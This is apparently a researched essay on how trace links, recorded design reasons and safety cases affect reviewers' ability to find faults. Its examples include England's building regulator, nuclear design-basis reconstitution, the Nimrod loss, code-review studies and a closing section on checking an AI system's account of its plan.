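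The regulator also made more use of conditional approval, which it calls "approval with requirements". An applicant can supply minor missing information later, but work cannot lawfully continue past an agreed point without it. This suits details that depend on a specialist contractor the developer has not yet appointed. The regulator will not normally let applicants defer test certificates or anything that could affect life safety. By late February 2026 it had decided 26 new-build applications through the batches and approved about 12, about five of them with conditions. Conditional approvals raise the approval rate even though those submissions are still incomplete.

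Applicants also got more guidance and more contact with the regulator's staff. Oram, an architect's technical director, says nobody knew what a good application looked like when the system began. The regulator and an industry council have since produced guidance with examples, and large developers now have account managers. One applicant planning more than 80 projects asked for early advice. After the regulator's staff reviewed the first applications and explained what was missing, the applicant could revise all the documents already submitted. In a case like this, better submissions can't really be separated from more contact, because the contact produced them.

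Staff could also get older applications approved by putting in more work. In January 2026 the approval rate for new-build applications left over from the old procedure was 87 per cent, after a median of 37 weeks. The regulator attributed the similar rate in London to the significant time and resources it had put in.

The evidence that submissions themselves improved is weaker. In January the regulator was concerned that 56 per cent of the Innovation Unit's decisions were on invalid applications. But the unit was new, and it could reject an incomplete application in a week but needed about three months to approve a good one, so invalid applications were overrepresented among its early decisions. It had received 99 applications in that period, of which about 22 (22 per cent) were invalid. From April to June, 11 of 57 new-build applications (19 per cent) were invalid. On this measure, applicants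 for new buildings were only slightly better at including the basic documents.

The regulator also reports that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster than poor ones. This is consistent with good explanations saving reviewers' time, but the regulator didn't publish a definition of "well-prepared". Applicants who prepare well may also have simpler designs or answer questions sooner.

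The regulator says that applications to repair existing buildings take 22 to 26 weeks if developers submitted them in 2026, compared with a median of 32 weeks for all such applications. Part of this difference arises because the 2026 figure leaves out the slowest applications, which were still undecided on 1 November, at most 43 weeks after they were submitted.

None of these figures measures how many design faults the reviewers found or missed. A higher approval rate could mean that designs are better, that applicants explain them better, or that reviewers are more lenient. Inspections of finished buildings should eventually help distinguish these possibilities, but by November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached gateway 3.

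### The complaint about delay

Developers complain mainly about how long this takes. The regulator is supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks, but the median for approvals in the latest figures is 20 weeks. For repairs to the outside of existing buildings, the limit is eight weeks and the median is 32. The British Property Federation blamed delays at the regulator for a 14 per cent fall in the number of rental homes under construction in a year. The developer Quintain waited more than nine months for a decision on one scheme at Wembley Park.

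Some of the delay affects safety directly. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that the number of residential buildings awaiting cladding work rose by 12 per cent between January and October 2026. Residents have to wait while the regulator decides whether the plans for making these buildings safer are good enough.

Galloway replied that many applicants could not demonstrate fire or structural safety, although the standards they had to meet were at least 15 years old. He conceded that he had underestimated how big a change the new system would be for the industry. In later releases, the regulator has promised more staff and quicker decisions but said that speed must never compromise safety.

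Applicants and reviewers both have a point. An applicant who writes "it complies" can hardly blame the reviewer. But Oram reports that review teams often asked for information they already had, and that similar applications received very different feedback depending on the team. An application can contain thousands of drawings and documents, and at first there was no guidance on how to arrange them, so some of the information reviewers thought was missing may have been there but hard to find. The Ariane board described much the same problem. Inconsistent feedback is harder to blame on applicants, because a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that two reviewers will apply the same standard.

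### Nuclear plants that had lost their design bases

An applicant in England can usually ask the designers for their reasons, but by about 1990 the owners of some American nuclear plants no longer could. Their reactors had been running for years, and some of the records explaining the design were missing or inadequate.

A nuclear plant's design basis consists of the functions each part must perform and the limits its designers worked to. For a cooling pump, it might include the flow the pump must deliver and the hottest water it must handle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concentrated on checking the design bases of plants about to receive operating licences, according to *Design basis reconstitution for an effective design control program*. Then NRC inspections and incidents at a few operating plants exposed weak records at older plants.

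The NRC found that in some instances, people without this information did not fully understand the original requirements, so plants were making modifications that could stop safety systems from doing their job. Inspectors found these dangerous changes without waiting for a disaster, so the evidence avoids one weakness of accident reports. As with Ariane 5 and MCAS, the trouble came when engineers changed or reused an existing design. However, we can't tell from this finding how often plants with good records made the same kind of mistake.

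Many utilities began to rebuild their design bases, which the industry called reconstitution. For the NRC's *Perspectives on Design Reconstitution Programs* (1990), a team visited six utilities and one reactor supplier and asked each the same questions about design changes, drawings, and the availability and accuracy of design documents. The NRC published the full results in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (NUREG-1397). It reports no clear consensus on what a design-basis document should contain, which supporting documents were the minimum needed, or what to do when one was missing or deficient. NRC staff agreed with the industry that each utility should choose the scope that suited it.

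For reconstitution, engineers had to find the surviving calculations, drawings and licensing documents, and compare them with each other and with the plant. If a calculation was missing, they might have to redo it. If the records and the plant disagreed, somebody had to decide which was wrong and whether the plant was safe in the meantime. The cost depended heavily on scope, because collecting old documents takes far less engineering time than redoing every missing analysis.

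A new calculation also may not recover the original reason. Suppose that, 20 years from now, engineers find the robot's 1.4 m/s limit with no explanation. They could recalculate how hard the robot must brake and test whether it does, but they couldn't tell whether the limit had come from something else, such as the stability of a tall load. If they fitted better brakes and raised the limit, the robot might stop in time but tip over.

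Letting utilities choose their own programmes did not solve the problem. In the mid-1990s the NRC found that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had not been keeping to its documented design and licensing bases. In October 1996 it wrote to the companies that ran US reactors and required them to describe how they controlled design changes. They also had to explain why they had concluded that their operating procedures reflected the design bases and that the equipment in the plant was consistent with them, so rebuilt documents alone were not enough.

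## What do experiments show about the value of trace links and recorded reasons?

The NRC found dangerous changes at nuclear plants with poor records, but it had no comparable group of plants with good records. Experiments can provide that comparison because researchers can give everyone the same kind of task and control who sees the records. Such experiments have found benefits from trace links for people changing a system and, in one case, for people judging a design. The evidence for recorded reasons is weaker and comes from people making, changing or reusing designs. No experiment seems to have compared how many faults reviewers find with and without recorded reasons.

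### Changing software with trace links

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested whether trace links help programmers in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). Their 71 subjects redid real maintenance tasks from two software projects developed by others, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on problem solving than on programming skill. With links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. In 2012, Mäder and Egyed had reported gains of 21 per cent in speed and 60 per cent in correct solutions with 52 subjects.

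People can often work faster by being less careful, so a gain in both speed and correctness is good evidence that the links helped. The subjects, like an independent reviewer, were working on a system they had not made. But a maintenance task also tells people what to look for. Someone asked to change the robot's top speed first has to find the speed governor, and a trace link leads to it. A reviewer of the robot has to find out that the floor matters without being given a task that mentions it.

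Rempel and Mäder then looked for the same effect in real projects. Mäder (2015) describes the study in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*. For each component of medium-sized and large open-source projects, they measured how far the existing links would support a particular development activity, and compared this with the number of defects in the component. Components with more complete links had significantly fewer defects, meaning that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Mäder's summary doesn't give its size.

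Nobody assigned links to these components at random. A careful programmer may both record links and make fewer mistakes, which would make the links look more useful than they are. A team that records its links thoroughly may also record its defects thoroughly, which would make the links look less useful. The experiment makes it more plausible that links are part of the cause, because it found the same kind of benefit when researchers controlled who had them. Even so, the components may have had fewer defects because programmers made fewer mistakes, not because reviewers caught more of them.

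Only a small part of the research on trace links examines whether they are useful. *Empirical Studies on Software Traceability*, by Charalampidou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, examined 155 studies published up to the end of 2016 and found that most proposed new techniques for creating links.

### Inspecting a design with trace links

One experiment measured people as they judged a design. It grew out of a project on safety certification in the maritime and energy industries, where the assessors are often outside bodies that had no part in the design, according to *SafeSlice*, a paper on the project's software tool. The researchers attended certification meetings at several suppliers and collected 66 distinct issues. Trace links were either missing or hard to identify, and the most pressing problems concerned the links between safety requirements and software design (Nejati, 2015, *Model-based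 design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing*). Without good links, it is difficult to determine whether a design meets its safety requirements (Nejati, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, *A SysML-based approach to traceability management and design slicing*).

Their remedy was a program that starts from one safety requirement, follows its trace links into the design diagrams and extracts a slice containing only the parts that bear on that requirement. A slice for the robot's half-metre rule would include the scanner, the brakes, the brake controller and the speed governor, but not the reversing buzzer. The researchers proved that if a requirement holds in its slice, it also holds in the full design. In one case study, they recorded 65 links for 30 safety requirements, and the modelling took about 40 hours. The slices contained 70 per cent fewer operations and 50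 per cent fewer steps than the original diagrams.

Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014) tested the slices in *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*. They planted faults in the structure and behaviour of a design and asked master's students to inspect it. One group received only the design, and the other also received the relevant slices. They report that the slices significantly reduced inspection effort and made the inspectors' decisions more correct and more certain.

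This is the best experimental evidence that a reviewer's results depend on what comes with the design. Both groups had the whole design, so the students without slices could have found everything the others found. They did worse because the relevant parts were harder to pick out, and Ariane's outside reviewers had a similar difficulty.

The result is only limited evidence for ordinary trace links. The slices combined links with a program that removed irrelevant detail, so a plain traceability table might help much less. The method's inventors ran the experiment themselves, with students as the inspectors. The inspectors were doing verification, so the experiment doesn't show whether slices help anyone notice a missing assumption, such as the assumption that the robot's floor is dry.

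### Changing and reusing designs with recorded reasons

The closest equivalent to Mäder and Egyed's experiment for recorded reasons is a much smaller controlled experiment, published in 2000. In it, 17 people from industry and universities predicted which parts of two complex embedded systems a change would affect. Participants who had a document explaining the reasons for the architecture were significantly faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Participants generally considered the document helpful.

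Because that document was written after the design was finished, the gain on the first system gives a little support to Parnas and Clements, who thought a tidy account written afterwards could serve readers well. The result on the second system is inconclusive. The document may have been useless there, or the experiment, with only 17 subjects, may have been too small to detect a benefit.

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who were reusing an earlier mechanical engineering design and had documents describing the solution and the reasons for decisions. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that these documents answered 41 per cent of the designers' questions, including questions about the reasons for decisions and the possible alternatives. The unanswered questions included those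 about the properties of interfaces and how the product carried out its functions.

The recorded reasons answered 41 per cent of the questions in Karsenty's study, which is a respectable share for one kind of document. An interface control document or a good description of the design should answer the rest, so the result suggests that a submission needs those as well as the reasons. But the percentage only counts answered questions, and answering a question doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

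Falessi and colleagues halved the record by keeping only the items people had needed at least half the time, but another test is also needed to find out whether people do as well with the shorter version. The rule may suit reviewers badly, because they look for unusual conditions, and a rarely needed item can be the one that exposes a fault. For example, most people who open the file have no use for the robot's dry-floor assumption, so someone applying the rule might well delete it.

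### Whether writing reasons improves the design

Recording reasons could also help by making designers think more carefully, leaving reviewers fewer faults to find. In *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues (2019) gave some of ten experienced architects a method for recording their reasons while they worked. Those architects produced better designs than the rest, and across the experiment better rationale correlated strongly with higher design quality. The correlation may exist because good architects are better at both designing and explaining. That would explain the advantage of the group with the method only if the stronger architects happened to be in it, which is possible with so few people.

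Sutcliffe and Ryan had less encouraging results with QOC, the notation of questions, options and criteria. They spent 20 minutes teaching it to about 12 software designers from one company, then gave the group 15 minutes to sketch the choices for a safety device that had to handle a gas jet without causing an explosion. The designers spent 31 per cent of their discussion on the notation, for instance whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. They spent 24 per cent on alternative designs and 2 per cent on the people who would use the device.

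Six of the designers later rated how well the resulting diagram included the relevant options and criteria, giving it an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. A reviewer who received this diagram would have had a record of reasons that the designers themselves thought incomplete. The short training and the time limit probably explain much of the low rating, and there was no comparison group. Still, using a notation leaves less time for the problem. Eight months later, none of the designers who replied had used QOC again.

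Other studies that Sutcliffe and Ryan cite also report mixed results. In one, students found QOC very useful for organising and documenting a design but less useful for communicating it, which is the use that matters to a reviewer.

### What code reviewers look for

Programmers review each other's work every day, so code review provides far more data than reviews of spacecraft or tall buildings. On many projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which contains the edited code, a title and usually a description. Other programmers comment on it and decide whether to merge it into the product.

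Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that the rationale is what reviewers most need to understand a change, and that they rely mainly on the description to find it.

*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) records the questions that reviewers at one company asked during reviews. One reviewer begins by checking whether they know what the author wants to do. Many open the original request in the company's issue tracker, and one explained that authors differ in how much they write about a change. These reviewers are following a trace link to find a reason. Another reviewer, while wondering what problem a change was meant to solve, noticed that its scope seemed to have grown and that the authors had "done a bunch of other stuff". A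 reviewer could spot the robot's fast mode the same way, by comparing what the designers built with what somebody asked for.

*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how reviewers start with the title and description, form their own idea of what an ideal change would look like, and compare the code with it. This is partly the reconstruction that the rival view relies on, but reviewers need to know the purpose of the change before they can imagine a better version of it. Some of them had also helped to write the original request or attended planning meetings, so they had less to look up, but doing the same would make an independent reviewer less independent.

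Reviewers' experience seems to matter a good deal. According to the studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the share of a reviewer's comments that are useful rises during their first year and falls when a change touches more files. Parts of a program also tend to have more defects after release when their reviewers more often lack expertise in them. These findings fit the rival view that a good reviewer matters more than a good record, but they fit the main claim equally well if experienced reviewers do better because they remember the reasons that newcomers would have to read.

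### Whether explanations change the outcome of a review

All this shows that reviewers want reasons and look for them. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) examined whether explanations affect the result, using about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. They sorted the advice in 22 sources on description writing into eight elements and used a language model to identify most of these elements in the descriptions. They then compared pull requests with and without each element, allowing for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience.

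The table gives the odds that reviewers accepted a pull request containing each element, relative to one without it. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Element of the description | Share with it | Relative odds of acceptance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | 55% | 1.01 | No |
| Explanation of the code | 55% | 1.21 | Yes |
| Link to the related issue | 45% | 1.09 | No |
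| Kind of feedback wanted | 16% | 1.72 | Yes |
| Explanation of the tests | 14% | 1.01 | No |
| Order in which to read the files | 6% | 0.35 | No |

Even the largest significant odds ratio, 1.72, represents a smaller increase in acceptance than it may appear to, because it multiplies the odds of acceptance, not the probability. If reviewers would otherwise accept 80 of every 100 pull requests, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 1.72 gives odds of 6.88, or about 87 acceptances in 100. For an explanation of the code, the same calculation gives about 83.

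The reason for the change is missing from the table. The language model was bad at recognising reasons: in a check of 100 descriptions, only 30 per cent of those it marked as containing one really did. The researchers therefore dropped this element. Their study, which is much larger than any of the experiments, has no result for the element closest to design rationale. (The eighth element, screenshots, was relevant only to some changes.)

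Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a review worked, because a clear explanation could raise the acceptance rate either by helping reviewers recognise a good change or by persuading them to accept a bad one. The England building regulator's approval figures have the same weakness. Reopened pull requests are a slightly better measure of missed faults, since bugs are a common reason for reopening. Asking for a particular kind of feedback was related to every other outcome measured, such as the number of comments, but was not significantly related to reopening.

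The researchers also surveyed developers and received 57 valid responses. Sixty per cent said descriptions were very or extremely important, and they most consistently valued the purpose, the reason and links to issues. Developers valued some elements that made little measurable difference to acceptance. They may have been thinking of other benefits, such as having a history to consult later. The pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, before AI tools began writing many descriptions.

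Other studies of reviewers are related to this question but don't answer it. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which some reviewers received a change that mixed several purposes, while others received the same work separated by purpose. Reviewers of the separated version thought it was better organised, but the experiment found no evidence that they understood the rationale any better. It varied how the change was divided and did not test the effect of explaining it. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), participants read automatically generated summaries of a change's goal, the need for it and the alternatives, then judged whether the summaries would save effort compared with reading the code and its original message alone. Their judgements measure perceived usefulness, and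 people can find an explanation helpful without noticing what it leaves out.

### The experiment that is still missing

In experiments, inspectors did better when trace links led them to the parts of a design that served each requirement, which supports the claim that reviewers miss faults when they have no record of a choice's purpose. The evidence that reviewers also miss faults when they lack the reasons for a choice, or the limits within which it is valid, still comes from cases such as Ariane 5. The experiments on reasons make it plausible that such records would help a reviewer, because judging a design requires understanding it, as does predicting the effects of a change.

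A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers would plant several faults in the robot's requirements and specification, give both documents to all the reviewers, and give half of the reviewers the decision records as well. They would then count the faults each group found, the sound choices it wrongly criticised and the time it took. Every reviewer should have the same total time, because reading the records takes some of it.

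It would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose 40 per cent of reviewers find a certain fault without the records and 60 per cent find it with them. Call these shares p₁ and p₂. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

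which comes to about 95. If the records raised the share only from 40 to 50 per cent, each group would need about 385 reviewers. Planting several faults in each design would reduce these numbers, but 10 or 17 people could easily miss a benefit that a regulator would care about.

Some of the planted faults should follow from a convincing but mistaken reason. Boeing's recorded assumption about how pilots would react was one such reason, and official guidance supported it. Reviewers who read a reason like that might find fewer faults than reviewers who had to think the matter through themselves.

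## Why are the records so often missing, out of date or empty?

Designers have little incentive to write down the reasons that could help a reviewer. *Design Rationale*, a page from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, explains that designers already know how their design works and why. Writing it all down is a lot of dull work and usually benefits whoever comes later. Designers often enjoy describing the interesting parts of a design to each other, so they are not being secretive.

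### Who pays for the record

Suppose the decision record for the robot's speed limit takes an hour to write and has a one in ten chance of later saving somebody 40 hours. On average it saves four hours, so the company should want it. If the chance were one in fifty, the average saving would be 48 minutes and the record would not be worth writing. Either way, the designer loses an hour and gains nothing, and may have moved to another project before anyone needs the record.

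Nobody knows whether recording the reasons for a design is worth the effort. In *Design rationale*, Burge (2008) found that more than 30 years of research had not settled the question, and that many of the projects, perhaps most, had little or no empirical evaluation. Falessi and colleagues considered a full record too much work to write, maintain or even read. Designers who don't record their reasons may therefore sometimes be right.

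Cost is only one barrier. Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale*, point out that designers cannot analyse every possible issue, so some of the reasons a reviewer might want never existed. They also distinguish between difficulties in capturing, retrieving and using reasons. A better tool for recording reasons would have helped little with Ariane 5, because the partners had a justification but outside reviewers could hardly find it.

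Trace links take less effort to record than reasons, but companies lack them too. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a project with a large, unnamed telecommunications company, which the researchers had not chosen for its missing links. The company's testers felt that the quality customers saw did not match the effort put into testing. To find out why, the researchers planned to compare requirements that led to few defect reports with those that led to many, and to examine the tests for each.

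The project required links between requirements and tests. These were generally missing, though people had assumed they existed. The researchers tried to rebuild them from the company's files, which was slow and in most cases impossible. The project stopped before they could try a solution.

The company had plenty of records. A typical specification ran to between 20 and 40 pages, and a tracking tool held each requirement's creator, its progress through development and its defect reports. Fucci and colleagues list the tool's main fields, and none of them is for tests, which the company kept in separate systems. A project manager needs to know a requirement's status every week, whereas probably nobody needed the link to its tests until somebody asked a question that involved several teams.

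We can't tell from one company how common this is, and a company with testing problems may be more likely than most to lack such links. Fucci and colleagues also knew of no evidence from industry for the common claim that a software project needs traceability to succeed. A manager deciding whether to pay for traceability would therefore have had little evidence that it was worth the cost.

### How a record goes out of date

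A record that is correct when finished can be wrong a year later. Engineers have to change the design to make the product work, but the product works just as well if they don't update the record.

Even a careful team falls behind. Suppose engineers correctly update the record for 95 per cent of design changes. After 20 changes, the chance that they have missed none is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the record is more likely than not to contain an outdated entry. A reviewer usually can't tell which entry it is and has to doubt all of them. Some of Boeing's certification documents for MCAS had this fault.

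Records can also go out of date when nobody changes the design, for example when the warehouse changes its cleaning hours. One defence is to check the record on fixed dates as well as after changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells projects to keep their list of hazards for the life of the system and review it at regular intervals. It also tells them to mark hazards that no longer apply as closed instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that somebody considered them.

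### Reasons written to fit a decision

Designers sometimes choose out of habit or convenience and then write reasons to fit the choice, which is called retrofitting. This goes further than the tidying that Parnas and Clements recommended, although the two can overlap. Tang and van Vliet warn that a recorded rationale does not ensure that a decision was well reasoned.

The robot's decision record gives two reasons for the speed limit: the robot must stop within 0.5 m, and the packing line needs at least 1.3 m/s. A limit of 1.4 m/s satisfies both, but so does 1.3 m/s. At 1.3 m/s the robot would stop in 0.412 m on a dry floor, leaving a margin of nearly 9 cm instead of about 3 cm. The stated reasons show that 1.4 m/s is acceptable, but not why anyone preferred it to 1.3. Perhaps the team had inherited a governor fixed at 1.4 m/s and wrote the reasons to fit it.

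A reviewer can look for retrofitting by asking which other designs the stated reasons would allow, and could ask the same kind of question about the reasons an AI system gives for its plan. A retrofitted argument can still be valid, but it misleads the reviewer about how hard the designers looked for alternatives.

Tang, Bex and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Software Design Reasoning*, tried to improve the thinking itself. They asked teams to do a design task and gave 6 of 12 student teams cards reminding them to reason about their decisions. They also compared two professional teams that had the cards with three that did not. Among both students and professionals, the teams with cards reasoned more. Teams that discussed their reasoning more also found more design rationale.

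In the robot example, a card with the question "What are you assuming?" might have brought up the dry floor while the speed limit was still easy to change. The experiment gives only modest support for this, because it had just five professional teams and people naturally reason more when prompted to. More reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults in the design.

### The Nimrod safety case

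On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out a system's hazards and argues that its operators have them under control. The Nimrod's safety case was in effect a satisfaction argument for the safety of the whole aircraft.

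The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The danger built up in stages as the manufacturers fitted one duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

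The safety case should have revealed this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Much of the analysis was missing. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

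Anyone could have found this out by opening the reports and counting, without knowing anything about aircraft. But the project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, a separate company that was nominally the safety case's independent reviewer, approved the work without reading any of them.

The project team then worked through the outstanding risks and classed H73 as "Tolerable". This made the record worse, because an open hazard at least shows a reader that work remains, whereas one marked "Tolerable" would pass any completeness check.

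Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. For more than half of that time, the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, so its history was weak evidence about the risk of a fire caused by refuelling. The belief also led people to treat the safety case as paperwork, because they were already sure of its conclusion.

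Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the staff at the aircraft's home base helped to write its safety case and very few knew it existed, although the people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have disagreed with it. He also said that consultants padded military safety cases generally, and that these safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and treated old aircraft as if they were still in the condition their designers intended. Auditors tended to check the process and not the substance, which the Ariane board's recommendation R9 had warned against.

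Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. One witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave believes a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, but he made that judgement with hindsight. His finding about the open hazards doesn't have this weakness, because it covers the whole record.

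Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at York University, that it is counter-productive to try to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had. They preferred to start from the hazards the system presents now and ask which controls are inadequate. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases.

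### Questions that make reviewers use the document

Poor reviews also let faults through on ordinary projects. *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues) cites an analysis that attributed 66 per cent of the defects examined to review deficiencies. Some work had no review or an incomplete one, and some reviewers had not prepared properly.

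Parnas and Weiss's active design reviews make it hard to approve a document without reading it. The designers write a questionnaire for each kind of reviewer, and the reviewers use the document to answer it. The designers then read the answers and discuss them with each reviewer, alone or in a small group, and may ask the reviewer to defend them. The discussion continues until the designers and the reviewer understand the issues, even if they don't agree.

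One of the A-7E questions asked under what conditions a function could be used and which assumptions described those conditions. *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) gives further examples of turning a yes-or-no question into a small task. For example, the designers ask the reviewer to write down a program's maximum running time instead of asking whether its performance is adequately specified.

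For the warehouse robot, the questions might look like this:

| A question that invites a "yes" | A question that requires the document |
|---|---|
| Is the speed limit justified? | How far does the robot travel before it stops from 1.4 m/s? List every recorded figure you used. |
| Does the record state the operating conditions? | On which floors may the robot drive at 1.4 m/s? Which assumption limits it to those floors? |
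| Is there enough margin? | How many milliseconds later could braking begin before the robot breaks the half-metre rule? |
| Is the record up to date? | Ask the site manager when the floors will be wet this week. Are the robots parked at those times? |

A reviewer with the full decision record and the stopping calculation can answer the first three questions: 0.467 m, dry floors only, and about 24 milliseconds. A reviewer who has only the line "maximum speed 1.4 m/s" can't answer any of them, and the designers can see from the blanks what is missing. To answer the fourth, the reviewer has to go to the warehouse, where they would notice an outdated assumption. Similarly, if somebody had asked QinetiQ to list the Nimrod hazards that were still open, it would have had to look in the reports.

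Because the designers write the questions, they may not ask about things they overlooked in the design. Parnas and Weiss therefore also asked a few people for a general review, and had programmers who knew the devices check whether the list of assumptions was complete.

The best figures come from a related method, perspective-based reading, in which each inspector reads as a particular user of the document would. In an experiment described in *Using Inspection Technology* (2000), teams using this method found 58 per cent of the defects in a software design on average, and teams using checklists found 43 per cent. A University of Washington course slide gives a rule of thumb from the software engineers Boehm and Basili that such reviews catch 35 per cent more defects than undirected ones. But another comparison found that individual inspectors detected about as many defects with checklists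 as with perspective-based reading, and that the method's main benefit was speed. It seems safer to expect better use of reviewers' time than a large increase in defects found.

Clements adapted active reviews for designs that lacked full documentation. The designer presents the design for two hours, and then the engineers who will use it try to write code with it. The engineers may not ask about the reasons for the design during the presentation, because the review tests whether the design is usable. This gives the rival view some support, as the FDA's story about the nurses did.

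### Recovering trace links automatically

Software can also rebuild some of the missing records. Researchers have worked on recovering trace links automatically since the 1990s, because people rarely record the links at the start and make mistakes when they add them by hand. Early programs compared the words in a requirement with the words in the code, so they had trouble matching a requirement that mentioned "stopping" with code that used the word "brake".

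Language models help with this problem. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, describe a method called LiSSA that works in two stages. First, a model converts each requirement and each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program can then measure how close a requirement a is to a piece of code b, commonly with the cosine of the angle between their lists:

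similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For each requirement, the first stage keeps only the closest pieces of code. In the second stage, a language model reads the requirement with each of these candidates and decides whether they belong together. Methods that prompt a language model don't need any existing links from the project, whereas most other machine-learning methods have to train on some.

Recall is the share of the true links that a program finds, and precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. High precision is difficult because nearly all possible pairs are unrelated. Hey and Frattini used two public datasets in which people had already identified the links. The last three rows of this table show the results if a program found 90 per cent of the true links and wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the other pairs.

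| | eTour (tourism) | iTrust (healthcare) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 58 | 131 |
| Code files | 116 | 226 |
| Possible pairs | 6,728 | 29,606 |
| True links | 308 | 286 |
| True links found | 277 | 257 |
| False links proposed | 64 | 293 |
| Precision | 81% | 47% |

The same program would be right about four times in five on eTour and less than half the time on iTrust. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because a program that proposed no links would still classify 99 per cent of the iTrust pairs correctly.

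The way requirements are written also affects recovery. Hey and Frattini checked the requirements for 28 kinds of flaw and ran five recovery methods on them. Sentences that did not begin with a noun phrase made recovery worse. Implementation details made it better, although requirements engineers usually count them as a flaw. The effects differed between types of method, so the best choice depends on the documents. The result for implementation details suggests that recovery is easiest when a requirement already resembles the code, which is where a reviewer needs the least help.

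A wrong link can be worse for a reviewer than a missing one, because it hides the gap. In the robot's traceability table, R3 requires braking to begin within 0.1 s and has no test. A program might link it to the "timed run", since both concern time, but that test measures only speed. Test coverage would rise from 80 to 100 per cent, and nobody would plan a test of the reaction time. The program might also link fast mode to R2, because both concern the robot's speed. Fast mode would no longer be an orphan, even though it breaks R2.

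Projects can avoid most of this harm by marking recovered links as proposals and leaving them out of coverage figures until someone confirms them. In the iTrust example, a person would read 550 proposals, more than half of them wrong, instead of 29,606 pairs, but would still miss the 29 true links that the program failed to propose.

Recovery also works only on what people have written down. A language model might have found more of the telecommunications company's links than the researchers did, but it couldn't link the robot's speed limit to a dry floor that no document mentions.

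## How much of an AI system's account of its plan must be taken on trust?

Human designers find it dull to write down their reasons, but an AI system can write a full decision record in seconds. People reviewing its plan are therefore less likely to lack reasons, but they have to decide which ones to believe.

Suppose the warehouse asks an AI system to set up its robots. The system proposes a speed limit of 1.4 m/s and writes an account of its plan. A reviewer can sort the statements in that account by what it would take to check them.

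| Statement in the account | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|
| At 1.4 m/s on a dry floor, the robot stops in 0.467 m | Redo the calculation |
| No route in the plan crosses the loading bay | Read the routes |
| The brakes slow the robot at 3 m/s² on a dry floor | Test the brakes |
| The site parks its robots while the floors are wet | Ask the site manager |
| The system chose 1.4 m/s because the packing line needs at least 1.3 m/s | Neither the plan nor the warehouse can settle it |

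The calculation and the routes are in the plan itself, so a reviewer can check them regardless of who wrote the account. A reviewer can check the claims about the brakes and the parked robots against the world, with a test or a phone call. The last statement combines a claim about what the packing line needs, which anyone can look up, with a claim that this need was the system's reason, which depends on what happened inside the system. Only claims about why the system made its choices require faithfulness, meaning that its stated reasons are the ones that produced its output.

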